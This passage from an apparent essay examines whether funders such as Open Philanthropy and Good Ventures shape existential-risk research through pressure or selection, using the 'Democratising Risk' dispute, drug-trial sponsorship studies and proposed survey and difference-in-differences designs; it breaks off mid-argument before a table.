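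Aaron Gertler, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed argument. Open Philanthropy had given FHI steady grants, and he found it inconceivable that the funder would cut off an institute with dozens of researchers because of one paper. CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grants to lose. He also assumed that some of the hundreds of researchers Open Philanthropy had funded at other organisations had written things it disagreed with.

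Gertler is probably right that FHI's funding was safe. By Cremer and Kemp's count, FHI had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and few funders would abandon that much work over one critic. But those grants came before the paper, so they don't show how Open Philanthropy responded to it. The paper also criticises definitions of existential risk by Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, and a funder that liked his approach would have wanted to support FHI anyway. The argument about CSER covers only half of the worry. The scholars feared that critics would be unable to get money, and an institute without a grant can still lose its chance of one. The outcomes of later applications by Cremer, Kemp and similar critics would be a better test.

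The strongest evidence in Open Philanthropy's favour comes from Cremer. In reply to Gertler, she wrote that she and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and that her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy "suggests the opposite". Someone who wanted to blame the funder is unlikely to have volunteered this. She thought Open Philanthropy might be behaving well while researchers further down the hierarchy acted as if it wouldn't.

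If so, the case is close to anticipatory self-censorship, except that the people who were afraid wanted someone else to keep quiet. The attempt failed, since the paper came out, but it could still have affected the wording. The published text was version 28, and Cremer says much work went into adjusting the tone for readers in effective altruism. She says the aim was to get the arguments a fair hearing, and doesn't mention money. Comparing the versions would show which passages were softened, but the authors would have to explain why.

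### How a warning becomes a threat

Later accounts of the case tend to be more dramatic than the original, and much of the change happened in a few comments:

| Where | How the wording treats the warning |
|---|---|
| Cremer's post | Scholars were "concerned" that criticism would make funding impossible to get |
| An early reply | Asks whether "the threat of withdrawn funding" was real or imagined |
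| Lukas's first comment | Puts it in quotation marks as a request not to criticise central figures |
| A later forum thread | Refers to "threats of censorship and defunding" |

In the first row, a colleague predicts what a third party might do. By the last row, this has become threats of defunding, and since only a funder can defund anyone, a newcomer will naturally assume that a funder made them. This could have happened without anyone being dishonest. The early reply was a fair request for clarification, and Lukas was paraphrasing a sentence he found implausible. But his paraphrase looked like a quotation, and other people then discussed whether someone had really said it.

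Each version calls for different evidence. One could confirm the original by asking the reviewers, but confirming a funder's threat would take a message or a witness from the funder, and Cremer has never claimed to have either. With a story like this, it helps to find the earliest account and check who is said to have done what.

The warning may still have been harmful even though it came from a colleague, because a scholar who helps decide who gets hired can frighten a junior author even if no funder is involved.

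### The dispute over Émile Torres

Another argument was about who wrote the paper. A commenter reported that Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, had said on Twitter that they co-wrote a "penultimate version" of it. The commenter called it "extremely deceptive" to leave this out, and asked whether Torres's involvement explained the hostile reviews, since the forum had by then banned Torres, about whom several people had complained.

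Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, which they invited her to look at in December 2020, and that she thought it needed major rewriting. According to her, the three then agreed to part because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content, Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book, and she expected the collaboration to be difficult. She acknowledged that Torres's reputation in effective altruism was also a factor, because she thought readers would dismiss the arguments if they saw the name. She said the published paper cites Torres where it draws on their work. She didn't recall anyone forcing her and Kemp to drop Torres, but acknowledged that someone might have said something to Kemp.

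How far the reviewers' hostility supports the funding explanation depends largely on which draft they had read and what they knew about it. Cremer says her post described only people who didn't know Torres was involved and had seen a completely different paper. If that is right, dislike of Torres can't explain their reaction. If some of them had seen the early draft, dislike of Torres might explain much of it.

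Two commenters in a later thread disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that Cremer and Kemp had withheld a fact readers needed to judge the reviewers, and that this made the rest of their account less trustworthy. The other agreed that hiding the authorship was deceptive, but thought that pressure over funding would have been just as wrong with Torres on the paper.

The second commenter is right about the ethics, but the first has a point about evidence, because Cremer's account of the reviews depends on which facts she considered relevant, and many readers would have included this one. That is a reason to ask for the records, but not to assume she made up the warnings. The version history and the emails sent with each draft should show when Torres's text disappeared and who had seen it. "Penultimate" and "very early" can't both describe the same draft, unless Torres meant the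 last version before Cremer and Kemp started again.

### When there are few examples to show

In January 2023 about ten people, most of them working on existential risk, published an anonymous critique called "Doing EA Better". It said that the effective altruism movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as technical corrections, but resists "deep" criticism of its basic methods or powerful figures. The authors thought that deep criticism would greatly reduce the critic's chance of getting funding, so most people were wise to keep quiet.

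They accepted that funders were sincere in saying they valued disagreement, but distrusted the promise because of which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds were, and how closely donors and leading scholars socialised. They had also heard of people whose superiors had censored them for criticising prominent figures. Only these accounts of censorship are evidence of pressure on a text, and they are second-hand.

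A critic asked for examples, and the authors replied that there were few to point to because fear keeps such work from appearing. They offered two, "Democratising Risk" and their own post, "Doing EA Better". The critic answered that publishing anonymously and then citing one's own anonymity as evidence of danger is somewhat circular. The critic also gave two counterexamples. Leopold Aschenbrenner had criticised the movement's views on economic growth when he was very young, and had benefited from doing so. A recent article that used interest rates to question common forecasts about AI had also been well received, although the critic had never heard of its authors. "Doing EA Better" might call both of these criticisms shallow.

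The authors are right that a shortage of examples doesn't refute their claim, but it doesn't support it either. Suppose outsiders would see few examples 80% of the time if fear of funders were suppressing a lot of work, and 90% of the time if it weren't. A reader who began by thinking such suppression was 50% likely would lower that to 47% after seeing few examples. The authors' first example adds little, because readers already knew about the case. If the stories of censorship the authors had heard included Cremer's, some readers may have counted it three times.

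Gertler had made a similar argument from the other side, writing that he had spent a lot of time looking for a "smoking gun" and had attended private meetings of the movement's leaders without finding one. His failure to find one is some evidence, but a frightened grantee would probably not have confided in him, since he worked for one of the movement's central organisations and was about to join its largest funder.

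Suppressed work leaves traces, such as old drafts, abandoned outlines and messages to co-authors. Someone independent of the funders could invite researchers to submit shelved work in confidence, check the dates and any messages that gave a reason, then publish the number of cases and their subjects without names. Several well-documented drafts would support "Doing EA Better", particularly if the researchers had written at the time that they were worried about a grant. An empty collection would count against it much more than the current lack of examples does, because researchers with shelved work would have had a safe way to share it. If the chance of an empty collection were 20% with widespread suppression and 90% without, the reader who started with a 50% belief in widespread suppression would drop to 18%.

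The claim about deep criticism needs a fixed definition of "deep", since otherwise any critique that is well received can be reclassified as shallow. People who don't know what happened to the authors could rate a set of critiques for depth, and someone else could then check how the authors' later grant applications fared.

A funder could also run an experiment by guaranteeing a random half of its grantees an extra year of funding, whatever they publish, and checking whether they then write more criticism than the other half. With a few dozen grantees, the experiment would detect only a large effect, and it would work only if the grantees believed the guarantee.

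### What the health survey can and can't tell us

Individual stories can't show how common pressure is. McCrabb and colleagues surveyed health trial authors, and 18% reported at least one attempt by a funder to interfere. The survey is a useful model because it asked about specific acts related to one particular trial.

The 18 authors who reported interference made 32 reports between them, across the seven kinds that the survey asked about:

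| What the funder did | Authors reporting it |
|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish unfavourable results | 9 |
| Asked for different conclusions | 6 |
| Delayed publication until a better time | 5 |
| Tried to discredit someone on the team | 4 |
| Asked the author to leave out findings | 3 |
| Discouraged presentations to certain groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis | 2 |

The most common item is also the vaguest. Authors could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially", and McCrabb and colleagues counted "a little" as an event. They didn't ask what form the reluctance took, so a funder who only sounded disappointed may be counted with one who blocked a paper. They also didn't record how the authors responded, so the 18% measures attempts, and we can infer little from it about how many articles changed.

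The survey is especially weak on private foundations, which matter most for existential risk research. No author with purely philanthropic or industry funding reported any interference, but Buckley (2022), in *Stakeholder controls and conflicts in research funding and publication*, points out that the article doesn't report how many authors had each kind of funding. If ten had philanthropic funding, and their true rate of interference was also 18%, there would still be about a 14% chance (0.82¹⁰) that none of them had any to report.

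The 18% is probably too low, even apart from the uncertainty about the half who didn't respond. The survey missed any trial that a funder had stopped completely, and it may have missed interference that authors were afraid to report even in confidence.

The period a question covers also matters. If each trial carried an independent 18% chance of interference, 63% of researchers who ran five trials would experience it at least once. Yet earlier surveys of Australian and Canadian researchers, covering about five years of work, found rates of 21% and 24%. Interference may be concentrated among a few funders or subjects, or the surveys may have measured different things. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply the 18% to a whole career or to another field.

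### A survey for existential risk research

Researchers may be reluctant to admit self-censorship when asked directly. In a small field, someone who dropped an argument for fear of a funder may worry that the funder will identify her from her answer. She may also be embarrassed.

A list experiment hides individual answers. Suppose 200 people take part, and the organisers assign them at random to two groups of 100. The first group sees four ordinary statements and reports only how many are true of them:

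- I have reviewed a paper for a journal this year.
- I have worked on nuclear risk.
- I have declined an interview with a journalist.
- I have changed the title of a paper after a reviewer's comment.

The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one: "In the past three years I left something out of a publication because I feared how a funder would react." A respondent who answers "two" does not reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of them.

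If the first group averages 1.7 and the second 1.9, the sensitive statement is true for an estimated 20% of people (1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2). Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so apart from chance, the difference should come from the extra statement.

Chance could seriously distort this estimate, though. If the standard deviation of the answers is 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −8% to 48%. A negative share is impossible, so the survey would show only that the true share is probably below one half.

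| Design | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| List, 100 people per group, standard deviation 1 | 20% | −8% to 48% |
| List, 100 per group, standard deviation 0.6 | 20% | 3% to 37% |
| List, 400 per group, standard deviation 1 | 20% | 6% to 34% |
| Direct question to 200 people | 20% | 14% to 26% |

The direct question looks far more precise, but its interval accounts only for sampling error. If half of those affected deny it, the true figure is 40%, well outside the interval. The list experiment gets more honest answers, but its interval is much wider.

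There are too few existential risk researchers for the third row to be realistic, so the organisers should try to reduce the standard deviation. They can choose ordinary statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's totals are similar. They should also avoid lists on which many people would answer "none" or "all", because in the second group those totals reveal the answer to the sensitive question. They could also ask the first group the sensitive question directly, after the list, and compare the results. If 5% admitted it and the list gave an estimate of 20%, some people might be hiding it when asked directly, although with 100 per group the difference could easily be chance.

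One list can test only one sensitive statement. Self-censorship is a good choice because people have the most reason to hide it. The organisers could ask directly about other things, including the kind of warning Cremer described. They could ask whether a colleague had ever advised against publishing because of a funder and, if so, in what year, whether in writing, whether the colleague claimed to speak for the funder, and what happened to the text. They should also ask about fear of colleagues, editors and employers. If 20% of researchers had dropped something for fear of a funder and 40% for fear of a colleague, funders would look like the smaller problem.

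A survey of only published authors would repeat McCrabb and colleagues' main limitation, so invitations should also go to former employees, unsuccessful applicants and people who have left the field. Ideally, nobody with money from the funders in question would run the survey. It should ask for few personal details, because an employer and a research topic may be enough to identify someone.

Even a good survey couldn't show whether a particular paper had lost a section because of a funder, but it would give readers a better starting probability than a guess. They could then adjust that probability using the paper's drafts and emails.

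## Telling selection from pressure in the published record

Suppose 80 of 100 papers funded by one foundation agree with the foundation's views. That result is about as likely if the foundation pressed its grantees as if it chose people who already agreed with it, so the count is almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. To distinguish them, a researcher needs to know what the same authors wrote before they were funded, and what became of the people who disagreed.

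### How a funder can change a field without changing anyone's mind

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that doctors used to prescribe to suppress irregular heartbeats, in the hope of preventing heart attacks. A trial published in 1989 showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

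Heart researchers had disagreed from the start about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard first proposed the theory behind them but was cautious about it. His group judged drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies paid for the quicker method. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs, while researchers with other views sat in the audience. Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, so he could truthfully say that company money hadn't changed his opinion.

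Winkle also took company money, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner count this as selection, since all the companies did was stop paying him. But a colleague who watched it happen could reasonably have concluded that the funding came with an implicit condition.

Holman and Bruner think three features of the field were enough to produce the bias: researchers began with different methods, the field rewarded productive people, and companies could choose whom to fund. They tested this with a computer model of 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. In the model, patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug is harmful. It runs in rounds:

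1. Each researcher tests whichever option she currently thinks is better, usually on 50 to 100 patients.
2. Her method has a bias, which Holman and Bruner draw at random. One researcher's way of measuring success might make the drug appear to work 49% of the time, and another's 42%.
3. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
4. A company funds everyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, for instance 3 percentage points. Each of them can then test more patients per round, 20 more in some runs and 100 more in others.
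5. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. Her replacement starts with random beliefs but learns her method from someone already in the field, and more productive researchers are more likely to be the teacher.

The company's money therefore has two effects. A researcher who can test 175 patients instead of 75 produces more of the evidence that her colleagues see, and is 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer (175 ÷ 75). Holman and Bruner's model excludes the possibility that a researcher changes her method or slants a result to please the company.

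Even small amounts of company money made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made them less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had no basis for selecting among them, and the effect disappeared.

Adding an independent funder could help or do harm. In one version, the funder supported anyone who tested at least about 75 patients per round, including patients the company had paid for. A researcher who could test 60 patients alone and 80 with company money would qualify, so the independent funder ended up supporting researchers the company had chosen, and the bias grew. When the independent funder ignored company-funded tests, the researchers did much better.

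In existential risk research, a second funder that judges applicants by publications and citations could repeat the first funder's choices, even if its money came from a different donor.

The model shows that selection *can* bias a field, but it can't be used to estimate how much of any real agreement between funders and the literature comes from selection. It also gives the company an unrealistic advantage, since the company knows every researcher's bias in advance. And it assumes that the funder favours the wrong answer. A foundation that was good at spotting sound methods could use the same mechanism to improve a field, and the resulting literature would match the foundation's views just as closely.

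### From 50–50 to 70–30

Suppose 50 researchers hold a view that a funder likes, and 50 reject it. At each renewal, the funder keeps 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. After three rounds, about 26 of the first group remain (50 × 0.8³) and about 11 of the second (50 × 0.6³). About 70% of the remaining researchers now hold the view the funder likes, although nobody has changed their mind.

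What happens next depends on who replaces the researchers who left:

| Newcomers | Share with the favoured view after 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the views of those who remain, in proportion | 57% | 64% | 70% | 95% |
| Come equally from both sides | 55% | 59% | 61% | 66% |

If the remaining researchers train the newcomers, the minority almost vanishes, but a steady supply of outsiders would hold the split at about two to one. The split therefore depends a good deal on whether a field recruits from its own fellowships or from elsewhere.

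Pressure could have produced the same 70–30 split if the funder had renewed everyone and 20 of the 50 dissenters had changed what they wrote. You couldn't distinguish this from selection using only the third-round papers, but you could by following authors by name, because some dissenters would disappear under selection, whereas under pressure they would stay and switch positions.

Selection at renewal also gives researchers a reason to change their conclusions. If the difference between the funder's 80% and 60% renewal rates reflects researchers' conclusions and not the quality of their work, conditionality is 0.2, and a dissenter would raise her chance of renewal by 20 percentage points by switching. This incentive can exist even if the funder is only backing work it believes in, because grantees can see who gets renewed.

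### What the largest funder stopped paying for

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some subjects, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that new causes had taken more of its leaders' time than planned, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they found more convincing. It also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

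Good Ventures did not list the subjects it was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one example of a new area that it would not fund. Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, also apologised to the grantees who had lost support and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. In the discussion below the update, a commenter listed the subjects they knew had been dropped, which were wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing.

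Most of that list has little to do with existential risk, but digital minds matter a lot to people who work on s-risks, since a future civilisation could create such minds in enormous numbers. The research group Rethink Priorities said it had lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals, and thought it had probably also lost significant funding for work on digital minds. If papers on digital minds became rarer after 2024, that would be good evidence of selection by subject, but it wouldn't show that anyone had discouraged a particular conclusion about them.

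On 1 October 2025 Berger added that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, including research on the long-run future.

#### Habryka's criticism and the replies

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's main claim from a podcast. Habryka believes that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He says a project had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

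If Habryka is right, the funder was selecting projects for how they would look to outsiders, which could remove controversial work whether or not it was good. But Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong, so Habryka has a grievance as well as inside knowledge. The podcast's hosts called the episode "pretty one sided". Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

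Moskovitz, the donor, had already replied to some of this in the 2024 discussion. The comments appear without a name because he later deleted his account, but the context leaves little doubt that he wrote them. He said that every cause he funded took energy, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. For example, he said he wasn't yet persuaded that money for insects was better spent than money for chickens or pigs, and he would rather someone who felt strongly about insects took over. He also mentioned anxiety about retribution for his national political work, which he was willing to bear because he believed in the work.

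In an exchange with Habryka, he accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said that he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede so much, but his remark only weakly confirms Habryka's account, because he made clear that he was trusting Habryka's reading of how other people felt. It does suggest that he found the account plausible.

#### Politics and AI policy

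Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has said that Good Ventures told the organisation it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this limit was fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed, and that Good Ventures did fund groups that worked with Republicans. Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors. In his view, promising projects were scarce, and millions of dollars were available to fund more of them.

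One critic replied that the people who could do such work may never have come to Open Philanthropy's attention. Both could be right, because a funder with a reputation for avoiding a kind of work will get fewer proposals for it, and may then truthfully report that good proposals are scarce. The same critic's best guess was that publicly criticising Moskovitz could reduce the chance of a grant from Good Ventures, which would be an implicit condition rather than selection by subject. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues collected examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies, but these don't show that grantees felt free to criticise their own donor.

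#### Subjects that applicants can see are excluded

Some selection is public. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance lists six subjects the funder wants studied, such as international agreements and the policies of AI companies, and excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". An applicant who wants to study AI and unemployment can see that she should probably seek funding elsewhere.

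A funder can list the subjects it will fund without favouring any conclusion about them. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected many strong applicants to disagree substantially with most of its staff. It said it might fund research arguing that a policy proposal would be unfeasible or unwise. But it also told applicants that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve their chances, and gave them a reading list. Someone who thinks the whole perspective is mistaken may not bother to apply.

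Open Philanthropy said that it would not usually give feedback on the short initial applications. This saves its staff a lot of time but leaves rejected applicants to guess why they failed, and some may blame their opinions when the problem was the budget.

A funder can also redirect an established field. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing experienced people towards extreme and very unlikely biological catastrophes and away from more ordinary risks. Her complaint was about which risks the field focused on, and it would hold even if nobody's findings had changed.

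#### New donors from AI companies

Donations from Anthropic's staff may soon become another source of selection. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and in 2026 a $6 billion share sale was turning some of the staff's shares into money they could donate. Some of that money will probably go to organisations that evaluate AI companies or propose rules for them. Even if all the staff give sincerely, their combined choices could leave groups that want to stop Anthropic from building more powerful models short of money.

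One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum turned this worry into predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

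These predictions are useful because they could turn out false. The first is hard to check from tallies like Manifund's, which often list the fund that passed the money on rather than the person who earned it. If the second came true, it would be evidence of selection, because donors who disagree with binding limits would produce that pattern without asking anyone to write anything. METR's roughly $71 million in new commitments by August 2026 makes the third look doubtful, but a comparison would require the other evaluators' budgets.

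### What the drug trials show

Medicine has the most evidence on whether funders' interests show up in results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

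| Outcome | Ratio, manufacturer-sponsored to other studies | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

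A ratio of 1.27 would mean that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The interval for harms is so wide that the true ratio could be well above or below 1. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

The last two rows are the most relevant to concerns about existential risk papers. The sponsored studies looked at least as rigorous on the standard checks, and better on blinding, so a reviewer who assessed only their methods would have missed the problem. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias came from how authors wrote up their findings.

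*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides more recent figures. Among these heavily cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 funded by industry and other sources (80%). These percentages may partly reflect selection, because companies tend to run large trials of drugs they expect to work, and a success may attract more citations than a failure.

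Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided the first of these problems by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Overall, drugs appeared 49% more effective when their own manufacturers sponsored the trial.

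Selection of promising drugs can't explain that difference, because the drugs are the same. Oostrom found that manufacturers did choose better drugs and weaker rivals to test, which exaggerates the difference in simple comparisons between sponsored and independent trials. But most of the remaining 49% arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. Adding the unpublished trials shrank the gap, which was also smaller among trials publicly registered in advance.

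None of these numbers gives a usable estimate for existential risk research, where the main funders have no product to sell. It is clear what it means for a trial to favour Effexor, but it isn't obvious what it means for a philosophy paper to favour Open Philanthropy, whose own staff disagree with one another. Most clinical trials declare their funding, while Coefficient Giving lets its grantees choose whether to mention theirs. The field also has no equivalent of Prozac, a fixed comparison that independent groups test repeatedly. Researchers can still use Oostrom's method of holding the subject constant, varying the funder, and looking for the work that never appeared.

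### A test for existential risk papers

One way to test whether a particular funder makes its grantees less likely to defend an unwelcome conclusion, such as that some futures would be worse than extinction, is to compare each author's work with and without that funder's support. This is the closest equivalent to comparing trials of the same drug that had different funders.

To code the papers blind, an assistant first removes names, affiliations, acknowledgements and dates. Two readers who don't know who funded what then answer a fixed question about each paper, such as "Does it argue that some futures would be worse than extinction?" They could instead use a finer scale (omits the idea, mentions it, defends it in the body, defends it in the abstract) to catch softening as well as removal.

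If the readers agree on 90% of the papers and each answers yes for a quarter of them, chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement (0.25² + 0.75²). They have achieved 73% of the possible improvement over chance (27.5 ÷ 37.5), which is respectable for a judgement like this. In a small field the readers may recognise an author's style, so the organisers should also ask them to guess each paper's funder, and treat the blinding as failed if the guesses are usually right.

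The organisers should publish the question before anyone reads the papers. If they tested 20 questions at the usual 5% threshold, they could expect one apparent effect by chance even if the funder had no influence.

One test is to compare each author's papers from before and after the grant. The date of the first full draft is a better guide than the publication date, because a paper published in the first months of a grant was probably finished before the grant began. The award date can be too late a dividing line, since the author may already have been talking to a grant investigator for months. If nobody knows when the first conversation took place, the organisers could leave out papers drafted in the six months before the award.

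A study of funded authors needs a comparison group of unfunded authors with similar subjects, seniority, output and earlier conclusions, because the whole field may be losing interest in the question. The comparison will be imperfect. Some unfunded authors will be hoping for a grant from the same funder and may already be careful about what they publish, which would make the funder's effect look smaller than it is. Others may get the same donor's money through another fund.

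Suppose the results look like this:

| | Papers defending the conclusion before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded authors | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| Similar unfunded authors | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Difference | | | −10 points |

This calculation is called a difference-in-differences. It uses the unfunded authors' 5-point fall to estimate what would have happened to the funded authors without the grant, which leaves 10 points attributable to the grant. If the funder did nothing but select people with settled views, the result would be zero, however one-sided its choices were, because the calculation compares each author with her earlier self.

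Selection can still bias the comparison if views were already changing before the grant. A funder may prefer researchers who are losing interest in a subject and would have written less about it even without the grant. Data from earlier years would help detect this. If the funded authors' share had already dropped from 40% to 30% before the grant while the other group's stayed at 30%, the funder probably picked people who were already moving away from the subject.

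#### From an effect of the grant to pressure

Even a convincing 10-point difference would show only that the grant had an effect, which could happen without pressure.

| Why the authors changed | What the papers should show |
|---|---|
| The grant paid for work on another question | Fewer papers on the old subject, but much the same conclusions in those that remain |
| New colleagues or the funder's staff persuaded them | The change lasts after the money ends |
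| They feared for the next grant | The change is largest before a renewal decision and among authors with no other income, and fades once they stop depending on the funder |

Following the third row, one could look at what happens when a funder leaves. Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 and its partial return in October 2025 provide two dates. If former grantees had been holding back for fear of losing a renewal, some should have written more freely after the withdrawals. But those who hoped to be funded again might have stayed careful, so finding no change would be hard to interpret. The 2019 guidelines are another possible event to study, though there are very few authors.

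#### How many papers it would take

A real effect can easily hide in a small sample. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the study would detect the effect four times out of five if it existed. To tell 30% from 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 papers.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Larger effects need far fewer papers:

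| Difference to detect | Papers per group |
|---|---|
| 30% against 25% | about 1,250 |
| 30% against 20% | about 290 |
| 30% against 15% | about 120 |
| 30% against 10% | about 60 |

These figures are for a comparison of two groups. The difference-in-differences uses four, and each adds noise, so detecting the 10 points in the example would take about 580 papers per group, or roughly 2,300 in total, if the papers were independent.

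One author's papers tend to resemble one another, which raises the number needed. With five papers per author and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group would need about 640 papers instead of 290. Following the same authors over time offsets some of that increase, since their fixed opinions cancel out. Coding errors also raise the number considerably. If the readers misjudged one paper in ten, true shares of 30% and 20% would look like 34% and 26%, and each group would need about 510 papers instead of 290.

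There may not be 2,300 suitable papers on any one conclusion. Researchers could realistically pool papers on several unwelcome conclusions, chosen in advance, but the study would detect only a large effect. They should also report the range of effects they can't exclude. With 60 papers per group and exactly 30% in both, the 95% interval would still run from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 16. A funder that announced "no evidence of influence" on that basis would be overstating the result.

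### What the published papers leave out

#### Unpublished drafts

Oostrom's result shows why studying only published papers can be misleading. Suppose a group of grantees drafts 100 papers, 30 of which defend an unwelcome conclusion, and then shelves half of those 30. The share defending that conclusion falls from 30% of the drafts to 18% of the published papers (15 of 85), even though the grantees wrote exactly what they wanted to in all 85.

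The published papers would show a fall from 30% to 18%, but not whether the authors had stopped believing the conclusion, stopped writing about it or stopped publishing what they wrote. Dated drafts would show which of these had happened.

Institutes could make it much easier to tell selection from pressure by publicly listing their planned papers at the start of a grant, much as trial organisers register trials in advance. An outsider could then see which papers never appeared and ask why. Papers are often abandoned because the idea didn't work, so the outsider would need to compare how often this happens to papers the funder would welcome and to those it wouldn't.

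#### Rejected applications

Applications are the best direct evidence on selection, since they show whom the funder turned down. One group of readers could code each application for its likely conclusion, and a second group, who don't know the funder's decision, could rate its quality. If the funder accepted 30 of 60 good proposals from people who share its outlook, and 15 of 60 equally good ones from people who don't, it would be selecting on outlook, whether or not its staff realised it.

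Rejected applicants also make good controls for the test above, particularly those who narrowly missed out. They wanted the same money at the same time as the successful applicants, and luck may have decided who got it.

But the applications are also an incomplete record, because Coefficient Giving's investigators usually find grantees themselves. Many people who might have had a grant never applied, so they were never rejected. If anyone kept a list of the people investigators considered but didn't contact, it would be at least as informative as the applications.

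#### Failed predictions

Grantees' predictions can help show whether their agreement with a funder is a problem, whatever caused it. If the funder chose them because they were right, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's. If it chose them for their opinions, or frightened them into agreement, their errors should tend to lie in the direction the funder favours.

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but researchers also predict nearer events, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test by a given date or whether a government will adopt a proposed rule. Suppose funded authors gave 20 such events a 70% chance each, and 10 happened instead of the expected 14. That shortfall is about two standard deviations if the events are independent, but it is weaker evidence of error if they all depended on the same trend. If unfunded authors had made the same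 mistake, funding would be an unlikely explanation.

The heart drugs failed a test of this kind. Their supporters expected patients who took them to live longer, but the 1989 trial showed the reverse. Holman and Bruner point out that many of the researchers who led that trial had also taken industry money.

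## What funders and authors should disclose

A two-sentence disclosure from a grant investigator or an author could be more useful to a reader than a large statistical study. The investigator knows what she asked for, and the author usually knows what he changed. Because they seldom publish this, outsiders need old drafts, rejected applications and hundreds of papers to detect a funder's influence.

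### The argument against hidden conditions

The case against hiding a condition from readers has four premises:

1. Readers treat the balance of published work as evidence of what informed people think.
2. A condition that discourages one conclusion makes that balance misleading.
3. Readers who know about the condition can allow for it, at least roughly, and readers who don't know can't.
4. It is wrong to leave people with a misleading picture of the evidence when a warning would be easy and harmless.

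If these are right, hiding a condition can be wrong even when imposing it was reasonable.

Suppose a policy adviser finds ten papers on whether the long-term future will be good. Nine are optimistic and one is pessimistic, so she estimates that 10% of expert opinion is pessimistic. She doesn't know that institutes, hoping to please a funder, withheld 80% of the pessimistic papers and none of the optimistic ones. If the one pessimistic paper she found is the 20% that was published, researchers wrote five. Pessimistic papers therefore make up 5 of the 14 written, or 36%.

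The adviser would see the same ten papers in every row of this table:

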